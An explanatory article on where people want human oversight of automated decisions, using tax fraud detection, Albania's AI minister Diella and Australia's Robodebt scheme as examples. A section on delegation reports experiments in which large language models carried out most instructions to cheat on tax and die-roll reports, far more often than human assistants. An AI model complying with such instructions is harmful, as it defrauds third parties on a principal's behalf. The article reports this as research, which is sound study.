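# Where people want human oversight of automated decisions and where they do not: tax fraud detection and other uses

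## What a human can do in an automated decision

Human oversight is the role people keep when software prepares or makes a decision about someone, such as a decision on a loan or a tax bill. An official may approve each case, a court may hear complaints afterwards, or inspectors may test the software. Guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly treat oversight as desirable wherever software makes decisions. In 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI listed human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

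Tax fraud detection is the standard example of a use where people may want no human control at all. In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) argue that people find a procedure fair when it treats everyone alike and keeps personal bias out. An algorithm has no personal bias of its own, so people may prefer it to work alone in some uses, especially where they suspect officials of prejudice or of taking bribes. The paper presents this as an assumption before reporting a survey of the German public. It also cites earlier findings that point the other way. Nagtegaal (2021) found that people see algorithmic decisions as fairer when a human stays involved, and Starke and Lünich (2020) found that people also see them as more legitimate. When the paper appeared, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia and the German state of Hesse were already using AI to detect tax fraud.

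### Forms of human involvement

Suppose the owner of a small café reports a profit of 31,000 euros after deducting 9,000 euros for a van. The tax authority's software compares her return with those of similar cafés, finds the deduction unusually large, and raises a flag, an output that marks a return or a person as suspicious. How involved a human then is in her case depends on the arrangement the authority has chosen.

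| Form of involvement | What happens to the café owner's return |
|---|---|
| Fully automated decision | The software disallows the deduction and a higher tax bill takes effect. No person examines the case. |
| Review on request | The higher bill takes effect in the same way. An official examines it only if the owner contests it. |
| Human on the loop | An official monitors the software while it runs and steps in on exceptions, for instance when it disallows the van costs of every café in one town. |
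| Human in the loop | An official must approve or change the new bill before it takes effect. |
| Institutional oversight | Nobody need look at this café. Other people approve the software before use, test it on old returns, audit its results and publish them. |

The arrangements differ most in what happens when nobody acts. With a human in the loop, an unopened file holds the bill back. With a human on the loop, the bill goes out unless the official intervenes. Review on request leaves the work to the café owner, who has to notice the mistake and find the time and the nerve to dispute it. Institutional oversight concerns the system and not the single case, so an authority can add it to any of the others. (The law has its own definition of an automated decision, which does not match these lines exactly.)

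An override is an official's decision to depart from the software's output. Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a case. People often confuse the two. An official with wide discretion may never override the software, while one with no discretion may still have to, for example when the software has misread an invoice and the law allows only one correct figure. When an official overrides a flag, the file may look much the same whether she corrected an error, showed lawful leniency or did a friend a favour, and this ambiguity is a large part of why people both want and fear overrides.

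### Six stages of tax enforcement

To detect tax fraud, a tax authority makes a series of decisions. Six stages are common, though their names and order vary from country to country.

Software first scores each tax return for its risk of error or fraud. There are millions of returns, so no one can check the scores one at a time. People instead design the system by choosing the data, deciding what the model should predict and setting the score at which a return is flagged. A corrupt official who wanted to spare a particular business would have to tamper with the data or the rule.

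In audit selection, by contrast, an authority rarely has enough auditors for every flagged return, so a rule or a person has to choose which ones to audit. An official involved in that choice can have two separate powers. One is to drop a return that the software flagged, which a guilty taxpayer would bribe the official to do. The other is to add a return that the software passed over, which the official can use to threaten an innocent taxpayer. An authority could grant either power without the other. The argument that officials should stay out of tax fraud detection probably fits this stage best.

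Once the café is on the list, an auditor investigates. She asks for the van's logbook, visits the premises and learns that the owner also caters for weddings, which would explain the mileage. Software can read the logbook, but the auditor learned about the weddings through the visit and the conversation. A bribe can still work at this stage, even if no human was involved in the selection, because the auditor can pretend to find nothing.

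Assessing tax means deciding how much is due. Some assessments need only arithmetic, as when a bank reports interest that the taxpayer left out, and full automation is least controversial in these cases. Others call for judgement. For example, whether an official counts 60% or 90% of a van's mileage as business use may depend on how much the official believes the owner.

A penalty needs a further finding about intent, because fraud ordinarily requires it. The same wrong deduction may be a slip, carelessness or a lie, and the official who decides which often also has discretion over the size of the penalty. The café owner has much more at stake than she did at selection, and the evidence is about her state of mind.

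Finally, a human who did not make the original decision can hear an appeal. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists the right to be heard, the impartiality of judges and timely notification among the usual elements of a fair trial, and describes appeal to a human judge as an important legal safeguard. It adds that if an AI system's output is to support a judicial decision, the parties must be able to see and challenge the process that produced it. This condition matters for flags too, because an appeal is of little use to the café owner if nobody can tell her why the software singled out the van.

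A flag is therefore not yet a finding of fraud. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and describe these terms as their own rather than an established vocabulary. In the café example, the risk score is a prediction, the proposal to audit the owner is a recommendation, the assessment is a decision, and taking the money from her account is execution.

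It matters that a flag is kept separate from a finding of fraud, because most of the people flagged may be honest. Suppose that 2% of returns are fraudulent, and that the software flags 80% of the fraudulent returns and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 returns, it flags 1,600 fraudulent ones and 4,900 honest ones, so about three in four flags fall on an honest taxpayer. These figures are invented, but something similar can happen whenever fraud is rare and the software makes mistakes. If a flag leads to an audit, those 4,900 people lose some time, but if the authority treats the flag as a finding, it penalises them for something they did not do. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) cites a report by the research institute AI Now on cases in which automated systems led to false accusations of fraud or mistaken cuts to disability benefits.

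Nobody can judge the fairness of tax enforcement from the scoring software alone. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) argues that in high-risk decisions generally, the algorithm usually has a supporting role, unfairness can arise from its interaction with the people around it, and measuring the whole process is more informative. Even if the software selects cases fairly, a prejudiced auditor may treat the taxpayers unfairly. Similarly, when a poll respondent wants "a human" in tax fraud detection, the answer is hard to interpret without knowing whether she meant the official who picks the audits or the judge who hears the appeal.

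### What makes a procedure fair

The dispute over oversight is mainly about procedural fairness, which is how fairly an authority reaches a decision, rather than how fair the outcome is. *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt's review of workplace research, reports that hundreds of studies have found that judging something fair is distinct from liking the outcome. In one of them, Folger and Konovsky (1989) asked factory employees about their latest pay rise. The fairness of the procedure better predicted their commitment to the employer and trust in their supervisor, while the fairness of the outcome better predicted their satisfaction with the pay. If taxpayers resemble employees in this, a fair procedure affects their opinion of the tax authority more than their feelings about the bill.

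The usual list of criteria comes from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, wrote about how groups and whole societies allocate rewards, punishments and resources, and later researchers have applied his criteria to courts, inspectors and algorithms. There are six:

- Consistency: the authority treats like cases alike, so that two cafés with the same van costs get the same answer.
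- Bias suppression: the prejudices and private interests of the person deciding play no part.
- Accuracy: the decision rests on correct information and gets the facts right.
- Correctability: someone can complain about a wrong decision and have it changed.
- Representativeness: the people affected can put their side and have some influence on the process.
- Ethicality: the procedure respects general standards of morality. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, call this the vaguest of the criteria and narrow it to respect for rights.

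Machines tend to be better than humans at consistency and bias suppression. A scoring model applies the same formula to every tax return. Starke and colleagues note that algorithms do not get tired or inattentive, and emotion does not distort their output. A model also cannot take bribes, although the people who run it might.

The advantage is limited, because personal bias is only one kind of bias. Starke and colleagues list several ways bias gets into software: a model trained on past decisions can reproduce the prejudices in them, the data may cover some groups badly, and designers may choose a method that suits the task poorly. If auditors once singled out immigrant café owners, a model trained on their audits may consistently do the same. Consistency also has limits. Patient, in *Pitfalls of administering justice in an inconsistent world*, points out that rules may need adapting to new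 information and changed circumstances, and that consistency over time can compete with moral convictions and other principles. If roadworks closed half the high street for a year, a collapse in a café's profits is poor evidence of fraud, even if the formula previously treated such collapses as suspicious.

People's impressions of human inspectors are also more mixed than advocates of automation assume. Makkai and Braithwaite asked directors of Australian nursing homes about the government teams that had inspected and rated their homes. Of those who answered, 84% agreed that the teams had shown no bias against them on grounds such as race, sex or age, but only 51% agreed that the teams were fairly consistent in their work. Yet consistency was very good by one measure. When independent inspectors rated 50 homes, test-retest reliability ranged from .93 to .96, where 1 would be perfect agreement.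 Bribery was not an issue in this study, and people might answer quite differently about a tax office with a bad reputation.

Correctability tends to favour involving a person. The café owner can tell an official about the weddings, which the return had no box for, and the official can change the decision on the spot. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a laboratory study of algorithms that divide goods among people, found that clear standards alone did not make the division seem fairer and that explanations had mixed effects. Letting participants change the result consistently raised perceived fairness, in part because it brought human elements into the final decision. Dividing goods among participants is very different from a dispute with the state, where the taxpayer cannot simply rewrite the result, so the finding supports a right to have decisions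 changed more than it supports any particular reviewer.

A right of appeal may also go unused. When Makkai and Braithwaite asked nursing home directors whether complaints and corrections were easy, almost half neither agreed nor disagreed, probably because they had no experience of the appeal process, which was available but rarely used. Compliance improved in homes whose directors felt they had some control over the process, the criterion closest to representativeness. No other criterion was significantly associated with improvement.

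*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that when one of thousands of human adjudicators has a peculiar bias, correcting one of her decisions on appeal does little for the system and probably little for her later decisions. A court that orders an improvement to an algorithm, however, changes every case the system handles. Software is therefore easier to correct across all cases, though a person is easier to correct in a single case. Software also spreads mistakes more widely, because a faulty model harms everyone it scores, while a faulty auditor harms only the taxpayers whose cases she handles.

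### Three positions and the facts that divide them

Some people would leave officials out, arguing that where officials may be corrupt or prejudiced, a decision is fairer if no official can alter it. Others want a human in every serious decision because they believe nobody should suffer a grave consequence until a person has considered the case and taken responsibility for the result. A third group would check the system instead of each decision, arguing that approval, testing, audits and published results protect more people than an official who reviews one file at a time.

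Much of the disagreement is about facts, including what people want. Starke and colleagues found 39 empirical studies of how fair people consider algorithmic decisions. Twenty-three came from the United States, and eleven concerned criminal justice, the largest field. Almost all the evidence comes from Western democracies, so it is least informative about the places where taxpayers have the most reason to fear corrupt officials.

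Public opinion cannot settle whether software removes corruption and bias. People who can no longer bribe their way off the audit list may bribe an auditor to be lenient instead, and the data the software uses may reflect officials' prejudice. Leaving officials out of selection would then help less than its supporters expect, though it might still help somewhat.

The case for a human in every serious decision depends on officials noticing and correcting the software's mistakes and leaving it alone when it is right. If they approve whatever it decides, the café owner waits longer for the same mistake. If they override it mainly for people they like or people who bribe them, review makes the outcome worse, and the money would be better spent on testing the system.

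## The case for leaving the official out: bribery and personal bias

The argument for leaving officials out comes from research on corruption. Officials appointed to catch corrupt colleagues can take bribes to drop cases. *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2021) describes this as a corruption trap, in which the prosecutors and compliance officers who should fight corruption often become corrupt themselves. The risk grows when a few people decide whom to prosecute.

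They argue that software that decides without a human could get a government out of the trap. If its designers calibrated it correctly, corrupt officials could not interfere with its decisions. If officials make the final decision, they can change the results to let guilty people off, and the effort may fail. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, add that people tend to bend moral rules for their own benefit, especially under temptation or time pressure, while an algorithm has no interests of its own.

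The case for leaving the official out is strongest where the official might be too lenient. A café owner whose tax bill is unfairly high has good reason to appeal, and the appeal may correct it. But if a business bribes an official to forget its bill, neither will complain, and the taxpayers who make up the difference never hear about it. Appeals therefore do very little against bribery, even when the judges are honest, so the tax authority has to prevent bribes or look for them itself.

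### Pitfalls in the original argument

Köbis and colleagues also point out risks, starting with the data. Corruption is hidden, so a model has to learn from substitutes such as past convictions. The Brazilian project MARA used convictions to calculate a corruption score for individuals, so any prejudice among prosecutors could carry over into the scores. A tax authority has the same problem, because it knows about fraud mainly from the returns its auditors chose to examine.

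The second pitfall is balancing false accusations against missed cases, since reducing one often increases the other. The 2021 paper suggests that a government using such a tool internally can accept more false alarms, because ideally a compliance officer checks each suspicion before anyone acts on it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own case for automation. If the government removes the officer because he might take bribes, it also removes the check that made the false alarms acceptable. It would then have to set the software to accuse fewer people, and so miss more of the guilty.

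People quickly distrust software that an authority adopts in secret. Officials who feel constantly watched may work less, and the talented ones may leave. The paper also questions whether AI is always necessary, since a simple statistical model or an ordinary online form might be enough. In routine tax matters, a fixed formula can remove an official's discretion as completely as a learning system can.

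### From corrupt officials to tax fraud

Kieslich and colleagues cite the 2021 paper when they suggest that people may want no human control in tax fraud detection. They apply its argument about tools for watching officials to a different use. The paper expressly contrasts those tools with fraud detection, in which a government uses AI to inspect its citizens.

Much of the case for leaving the official out also applies to tax enforcement. An official who can take a return off the audit list can sell that favor, just as a prosecutor can take a bribe to drop a case. He has nothing to sell if he doesn't control the list. But in tax enforcement, unlike in the prosecutor's case, a false alarm falls on a taxpayer, who usually has less power than the state, and the tool belongs to the same government whose officials people distrust.

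The 2021 paper also gives little support for the claim about what people want. It notes that people are generally averse to algorithms making ethical decisions, but leaves to future research how much autonomy citizens would grant AI in fighting corruption. Surveys are therefore needed to find out whether the public agrees with the argument.

### Bought, biased or inconsistent

Distrust of officials covers three different complaints, and leaving officials out works better against some than others.

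An official who takes bribes does so knowingly. He weighs the money against the risk, so he responds to anything that makes the deal riskier or less profitable. Removing him from the decision prevents the bribery, and watching him more closely may also prevent it.

Prejudice is harder to deter than bribery because a prejudiced official may not see that he has anything to hide. If he checks every café owner with a foreign name more closely, he may think he is being careful. Each decision may look reasonable by itself, so a record of his decisions helps only if someone compares how he treats different groups. Replacing him with software won't help if the software has learned the same prejudice from his past audits.

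Officials can be inconsistent without any bad motive, since two careful officials may read the same mileage log differently. Software can remove this kind of variation, but clear guidance and a second reader can also reduce it. People seem able to tell inconsistency from prejudice, as the nursing home directors in Makkai and Braithwaite's study did.

Distrust of tax officials in an opinion poll may reflect any of the three concerns. If people mainly worry about bribes, they might be content with officials who are closely supervised. If they worry about prejudice, they would want to know what data the software was trained on, and would learn little from a promise that no human is involved.

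### A bribe in euros

A made-up example shows when a bribe benefits both sides. Software has flagged a taxpayer who faces 15,000 euros in tax and penalty if the audit goes ahead, and an official can drop the flag. The official has a 2% chance of being caught, which would cost him 200,000 euros in salary, pension and fines, so his expected loss is 4,000 euros. If he cares only about money, he will accept any bribe above that amount. The taxpayer gains by paying anything below 15,000 euros, so they might settle on 9,000.

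Now the authority starts to record every override, with the official's name and reasons, and inspectors check enough of them to raise the chance of detection to 10%. The official's expected loss is now 20,000 euros. He would want more than the taxpayer could save, so no deal exists. The turning point is a 7.5% chance of detection, because 7.5% of 200,000 is 15,000. As a general rule, a bribe is possible when

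chance of detection × official's loss if caught < what the taxpayer saves.

The rule leaves out the taxpayer's risk of punishment, which would make a deal even harder. It also leaves out conscience, which would lead many officials to refuse a bribe of any size.

In this example, the official stayed in the process and could still correct the software's mistakes, but there was no longer any point in a bribe. *Tackling Corruption With Agents & ICT* (Srivastava, 2017) quotes a popular formula that leads to the same conclusion: corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Under this formula, corruption falls if full automation removes discretion or if a log that people read adds accountability. The argument from bribery supports either measure, so it doesn't show that the official must be removed.

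Logging also has weaknesses. A log that nobody reads leaves the chance of detection at 2%. A company that would save 300,000 euros can afford the 20,000 the official now needs. An authority would therefore have to guard its largest cases another way, such as requiring the signature of a second official whom the taxpayer cannot identify. Honest officials may also become timid. If every override invites questions, an official who sees that the software has misread an invoice may decide that correcting it is not worth the trouble. Srivastava asks which forms of traceability reduce corruption and which promote it. An override log might do both, since it would also give the briber proof that the official had kept his side of the bargain.

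Removing officials may also change how taxpayers behave. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that when the situation was ambiguous, people cheated by smaller amounts if a human was involved in checking them. It also cites an earlier finding that people who intend to cheat choose to have a machine check them when its rules are secret. The paper therefore casts doubt on the idea that machines' greater ability to spot suspicious patterns will be enough to deter cheating. If people behave this way outside experiments, an authority that ends bribery in audit selection could lose part of the gain because taxpayers cheat more. Field studies of audits are needed to compare the two effects in practice.

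### Corruption further up

The main objection to leaving officials out is that corruption would move to the people who control the software, who could, for example, exempt a whole industry from scoring. Köbis and Starke, in *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence*, use the term "corrupt AI" for the abuse of AI systems by people in public office for private gain, and say that officials can do this by designing, manipulating or applying a system. Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the examples of a system manipulated to send extra funds to particular constituencies and a model skewed to support a result chosen in advance. Transparency International counts tax administration among the public services where governments could use automated decisions.

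The invented bribe also shows why people higher up would be tempting to bribe. Suppose 1,000 businesses would each save 15,000 euros, or 15 million in total, if a manager at the tax authority exempted their industry from scoring. If the manager faces the same 10% chance of detection and the same loss of 200,000 euros, he needs just over 20,000 euros, or about 20 from each business. Even a 50% chance of detection would raise the price to only about 100 euros each. A scheme with 1,000 members would be hard to keep quiet, but a trade association or one very large company could make the payment alone.

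A penalty that deters a clerk may be far too small to deter the person who writes the rules. If a tax authority automates audit selection but lets one manager decide exemptions, there are fewer people worth bribing, but that manager becomes much more valuable to anyone offering a bribe.

### Albania's AI minister

The best-known attempt to remove human discretion from a corrupt area of government is in public procurement. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, an AI-generated avatar, as the minister responsible for public tenders. Diella was already a digital assistant on the government's online services portal. According to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), Rama argued that AI would reduce corruption, nepotism and conflicts of interest by limiting human discretion in tendering.

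Rama's reasoning closely follows the academic argument. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him calling Albania a country of cousins, where everyone knows someone, and promising that tenders would be completely free of corruption. The government had the avatar, Diella, deliver a speech to parliament saying it had no relatives to favour and no friends who might want a contract. Yet Rama also said that the government was not delegating final decisions. Even by his account, procurement would not become fully automated, and a person who could be bribed might still make the final decision.

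Diella's actual work was more modest than evaluating bids, which was still to come. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, relaying a January 2026 New York Times report, says that Diella helped people apply for public services online, which ended an old practice of bribing officials for quick documents and appointments. This supports the case for leaving the official out, since a clerk who no longer controls the queue cannot take bribes for a place in it.

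In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed the director of AKSHI and her deputy under house arrest. AKSHI built Diella and runs the state's digital infrastructure. The case concerned the agency's own tenders, and El País reports that the allegations ranged from bid-rigging to the kidnapping and intimidation of a businessman to make him withdraw from a competition. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted in September that the agency was still under investigation on Diella's first anniversary. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* describes the former director and her deputy as accused of violating equal treatment in tenders and belonging to a structured criminal group. Prosecutors suspect that they favoured certain companies through unlawfully set criteria, and have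 seized assets worth 40 million euros from the former director and four other people. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

For automated decisions, the criteria matter most. If an official writes a tender so that only one company can meet its conditions, even impartial software that cannot be bribed will choose that company, and the contract will still be corrupt. A tax authority could similarly write an exemption that fits only one firm.

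Diella is nevertheless a poor test of whether software reduces corruption. These reports contain no claim that anyone tampered with it, and it was not yet evaluating bids when the director was arrested. But the case does illustrate that the people who build and run a supposedly incorruptible system may come under suspicion, and that citizens have little reason to trust the system more than they trust those people. Rama half-jokingly acknowledged this dependence when he said of Diella that "she is very loyal to her father".

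Alleged corruption in Albania also reached well above procurement clerks. Albeu's *SPAK closes investigation into Belinda Balluku, files five criminal charges!* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, prosecutors charged the former deputy prime minister in October 2026 with five kinds of offence, including nine counts of violating equality in tenders. In November, Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) reported that the case was going to trial. Software that replaced only junior staff would leave people at her level in charge of the rules.

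### Dishonest instructions to a machine

Experiments on delegation suggest a further reason to worry about the people in charge. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on what happens when people hand a machine a task that they could profit from doing dishonestly. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave the job to a simple program. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

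| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for the program, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| They chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people gave nearly the same results. The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Similarly, a tax official could spare hotels without writing "ignore hotels" in the code, by asking for a system that concentrates on promising cases and training it on data from years when auditors left hotels alone.

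In later experiments, participants gave written instructions to either human assistants or large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. In one version, participants earned money by sorting numbers, and an assistant then declared their income. They owed 35% of that income in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines, on average wanting them to declare 83% of the income, compared with 85% for human assistants.

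The difference in obedience was far larger. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% of them in the tax experiment and about 95% in the die-roll experiment. Explicitly banning the particular form of cheating was the most effective way to stop the models, but only when the researchers added the ban to the end of each user's instructions.

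Replacing tax officials with software makes sense where corruption comes mostly from below, but the case is weaker where it comes from the top. An official who can take a bribe can also refuse a minister's request to go easy on a friend, or tell a journalist about it. An authority that replaces its officials may therefore remove the only people in a position to resist corruption from the top.

The experiments differ from real tax office work, though. The participants were members of the public playing for cents, and they could not collude with anyone. The language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently. But a model that scores tax returns is usually much simpler than a chatbot and cannot refuse an instruction, so on this point the results may understate the problem.

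### When one rule is easier to inspect

Supporters of automation can reply that corruption at the top is at least easier to find. An inspector checking whether thousands of officials made honest choices would have to reconstruct what each of them knew and why they acted. She can test whether a formula favours hotels by running the same tax return through it twice, once as a hotel and once as a café, and comparing the scores. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Their die-roll results also suggest that an authority should make its managers write rules out in full, since people cheated much less when they had to be explicit.

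The reply holds only if the inspector can see everything that decides the case. She needs the version of the software that actually ran, the data behind it and any list of exemptions, because even if the formula itself is fair, a manager may keep a separate file of companies to skip. She also needs a system she can understand. Köbis and colleagues observe that the more accurate algorithms are often hard to explain simply. With such a model, she can test thousands of invented returns and still miss the unusual combination of entries that lets a favoured company through.

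The inspector's independence matters as much as her access, because having only one rule to inspect is of little help if she owes her job to the people who set the rules. In their 2022 paper, Köbis and colleagues are hopeful about automation but warn that governments may use anti-corruption software to strengthen their hold on power, especially where the rule of law is weak. They describe a Chinese project, Zero Trust, that combined 150 protected databases to estimate the likelihood of corruption among a public workforce of more than 60 million. A government could use that much information about its officials against opponents as easily as against thieves.

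For this reason, the same paper describes tools used by citizens and journalists as more promising. In Brazil, a program called Rosie da Serenata searches politicians' published expense claims and posts suspicious ones on Twitter. In Ukraine, a portal called Dozorro flags risky public tenders. Both can work because the records are public. Tax returns are confidential in most countries, and authorities also have reason to keep their selection rules secret, since a fraudster who knew them could write a return to avoid selection. Outsiders can therefore check much less in tax than in procurement, and the reply depends mostly on inspectors inside the state, who can also take bribes. The authority would have far fewer people to watch than before, but each of them could offer much more in return for a bribe.

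## The case for a human in every serious decision

Removing officials from a decision stops them from taking bribes for it, but also stops them from noticing when the software has misunderstood someone's circumstances. People who want a human in every serious decision think this drawback outweighs the benefit when someone could lose their income, home or reputation. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) likewise restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

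This position rests on four separate arguments: individual justice, the right to contest a decision, accountability and dignity. People often treat them as one, although they require a human at different points. An appeal may be enough for one, while another requires someone to consider the case before the decision takes effect.

### Individual justice

Whoever writes a rule has to decide in advance which facts matter. Nobody who designed the tax return foresaw that a café owner might cater for weddings, but an official who hears about the weddings can take them into account.

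Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns across a population, while the law's credibility has traditionally come from carefully evaluating the individual. She concludes that the growing use of these algorithms in judicial decisions is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Bonicalzi, in *A matter of justice*, warns that pursuing uniformity in courts can eliminate reasonable discretion, including the freedom to bend a rule when circumstances call for it.

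Both write about judges, who usually hear the two sides and explain their rulings. A tax official with five minutes for each file is much less able to judge each case fairly. A corrupt official who is free to bend a rule can also take bribes to do so. Still, the argument shows a weakness in the claim that software treats like cases alike, because two cafés with the same mileage are not alike if only one caters for weddings.

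An appeal can often put this right. Suppose an authority makes 10,000 automated assessments, and 100 are wrong because of a fact the rule did not cover. If 20 of those 100 taxpayers appeal and 18 win, appeals correct 18 errors. An official who had to approve all 10,000 beforehand would correct more only if she noticed at least 19 of the errors. That may be difficult, because she would usually be looking at the same data as the software, and the missing fact is not in it. These figures are invented, but in general approval beforehand corrects more errors than appeals when

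share of errors the official notices > share of wronged people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed.

The comparison leaves out correct decisions that the official might wrongly change. Experiments on reviewers' accuracy can help estimate how many there would be. The comparison also counts an error corrected late as equal to one prevented. Appeals work less well when the people affected are ill, frightened or poor, because few of them will appeal, and when the harm is hard to reverse, as with an eviction. In those cases individual justice does require a human to review the case before the decision, preferably one who talks to the person as well as reading the file.

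### The right to contest a decision

Someone facing a serious decision should be able to see the case against her and answer it to a person who can change the result. She often knows things the authority does not. Many people would also say she has a right to speak even if nothing she says will change the result.

Most of this does not need a human in every case. Software can send the notice, accept an invoice as evidence and withdraw the claim if the invoice settles the matter. A human is needed when the authority rejects her answer, because someone then has to judge whose account to believe. Review on request can therefore be enough under this argument, as long as the notice explains the decision and gives her enough time to respond.

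The authority should also wait for the result before it collects the money. Otherwise the café owner may have to borrow to pay a bill she does not owe, and winning a year later will not undo all the damage. A right to answer is also worth little if the authority has no real evidence and expects her to prove it wrong.

### Accountability

An official can be held accountable for a decision in ways that software cannot. The taxpayer can ask him for his reasons, and his superiors can discipline him if those reasons are bad. He can also give evidence under oath, resign or lose his pension. Supporters of human involvement add that an official will take more care over a decision if he has to put his name to it.

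That is plausible when the official controls the result. But a clerk who approves 200 files a day did not choose the model or its data, and has little time to question either. If the law makes him answerable for the model's mistakes, he may take the blame instead of the people who bought it.

Accountability therefore needs a human with real control, and who that is depends on the decision. When an assessment follows mechanically from a rule, whoever approved the rule is responsible and need not see the individual case. But a finding that the café owner lied is a judgement about her in particular, so a person has to make it before the penalty takes effect. Appeal judges can answer for their own rulings, but not for an accusation that no person made.

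### Dignity

The argument from dignity is that a person owes another person some thought before doing her serious harm, even if the software never makes a mistake. Better software weakens the argument from individual justice, because fewer people need an exception to the rule, but it does not address the objection that nobody considered the person at all.

An appeal does not fully answer this objection. By the time a judge hears the café owner, the state has already called her a fraud without anyone considering whether she is one. Dignity is therefore the strongest argument for involving a human before the decision, at least when the decision judges someone's character. The argument is much weaker when software adds bank interest that she forgot to declare. She may even prefer that no stranger reads her bank statements.

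However, a human's involvement does not guarantee that anyone thinks about the case, and it is much harder for a law to require attention than a signature. Officials can be contemptuous, and one who clicks "approve" without reading the file has given the café owner no more consideration than the software did.

### Robodebt

Australian inquiries have detailed what can happen when a government takes people out of serious decisions. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the department's tax data showed only annual income.

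The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department divided a person's annual income by the number of fortnights in the year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

A hypothetical student works full time from July, when the Australian tax year begins, until December. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000. In January she quits to study, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400 a fortnight.

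| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Overpayment on the real figures | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Overpayment on the averaged figures | No benefit claimed | A$300 |

Over the 13 fortnights of study, averaging produces a debt of A$3,900, although she owes nothing. The example resembles the case of Deanna Amato, who worked full time for half the tax year and then stopped to study. Her test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy, a website on tax policy.

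Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few benefit recipients did. Austaxpolicy summarises an analysis for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. The analysis found that fewer than 3% of young people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% of people on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

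The department had reason to know this before it began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated manually. The figure does not show how large the differences were, but it was ample warning against relying on averages alone. In the same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Officials later removed the explicit references to averaging from the proposal, and the version that reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015 promised no change in how the department assessed income.

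In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from roughly 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission, estimated that the government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Official counts vary, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

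The New Daily (2026) reports that some people affected by Robodebt went without food, some took their own lives, and the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That total includes a further settlement of A$548.5 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. In that case, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The original settlement had collapsed after the Royal Commission revealed new evidence.

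The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that it made many people feel like criminals. This is the harm described in the argument from dignity, and those who owed nothing were also wrongly suspected. The Commission also heard that there was very little fraud in the welfare system.

### Whether Robodebt lacked a reviewer

Information Age reports that the Australian government took humans out of the Robodebt process so that it could raise as many debts in a week as the responsible department usually raised in a year. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

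Staff had occasionally used income averaging before the scheme, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other information suggesting that her income was regular. The Attorney-General's Department describes averaging under those conditions as legitimate. The old procedure worked because somebody checked whether the average was accurate for the recipient before relying on it.

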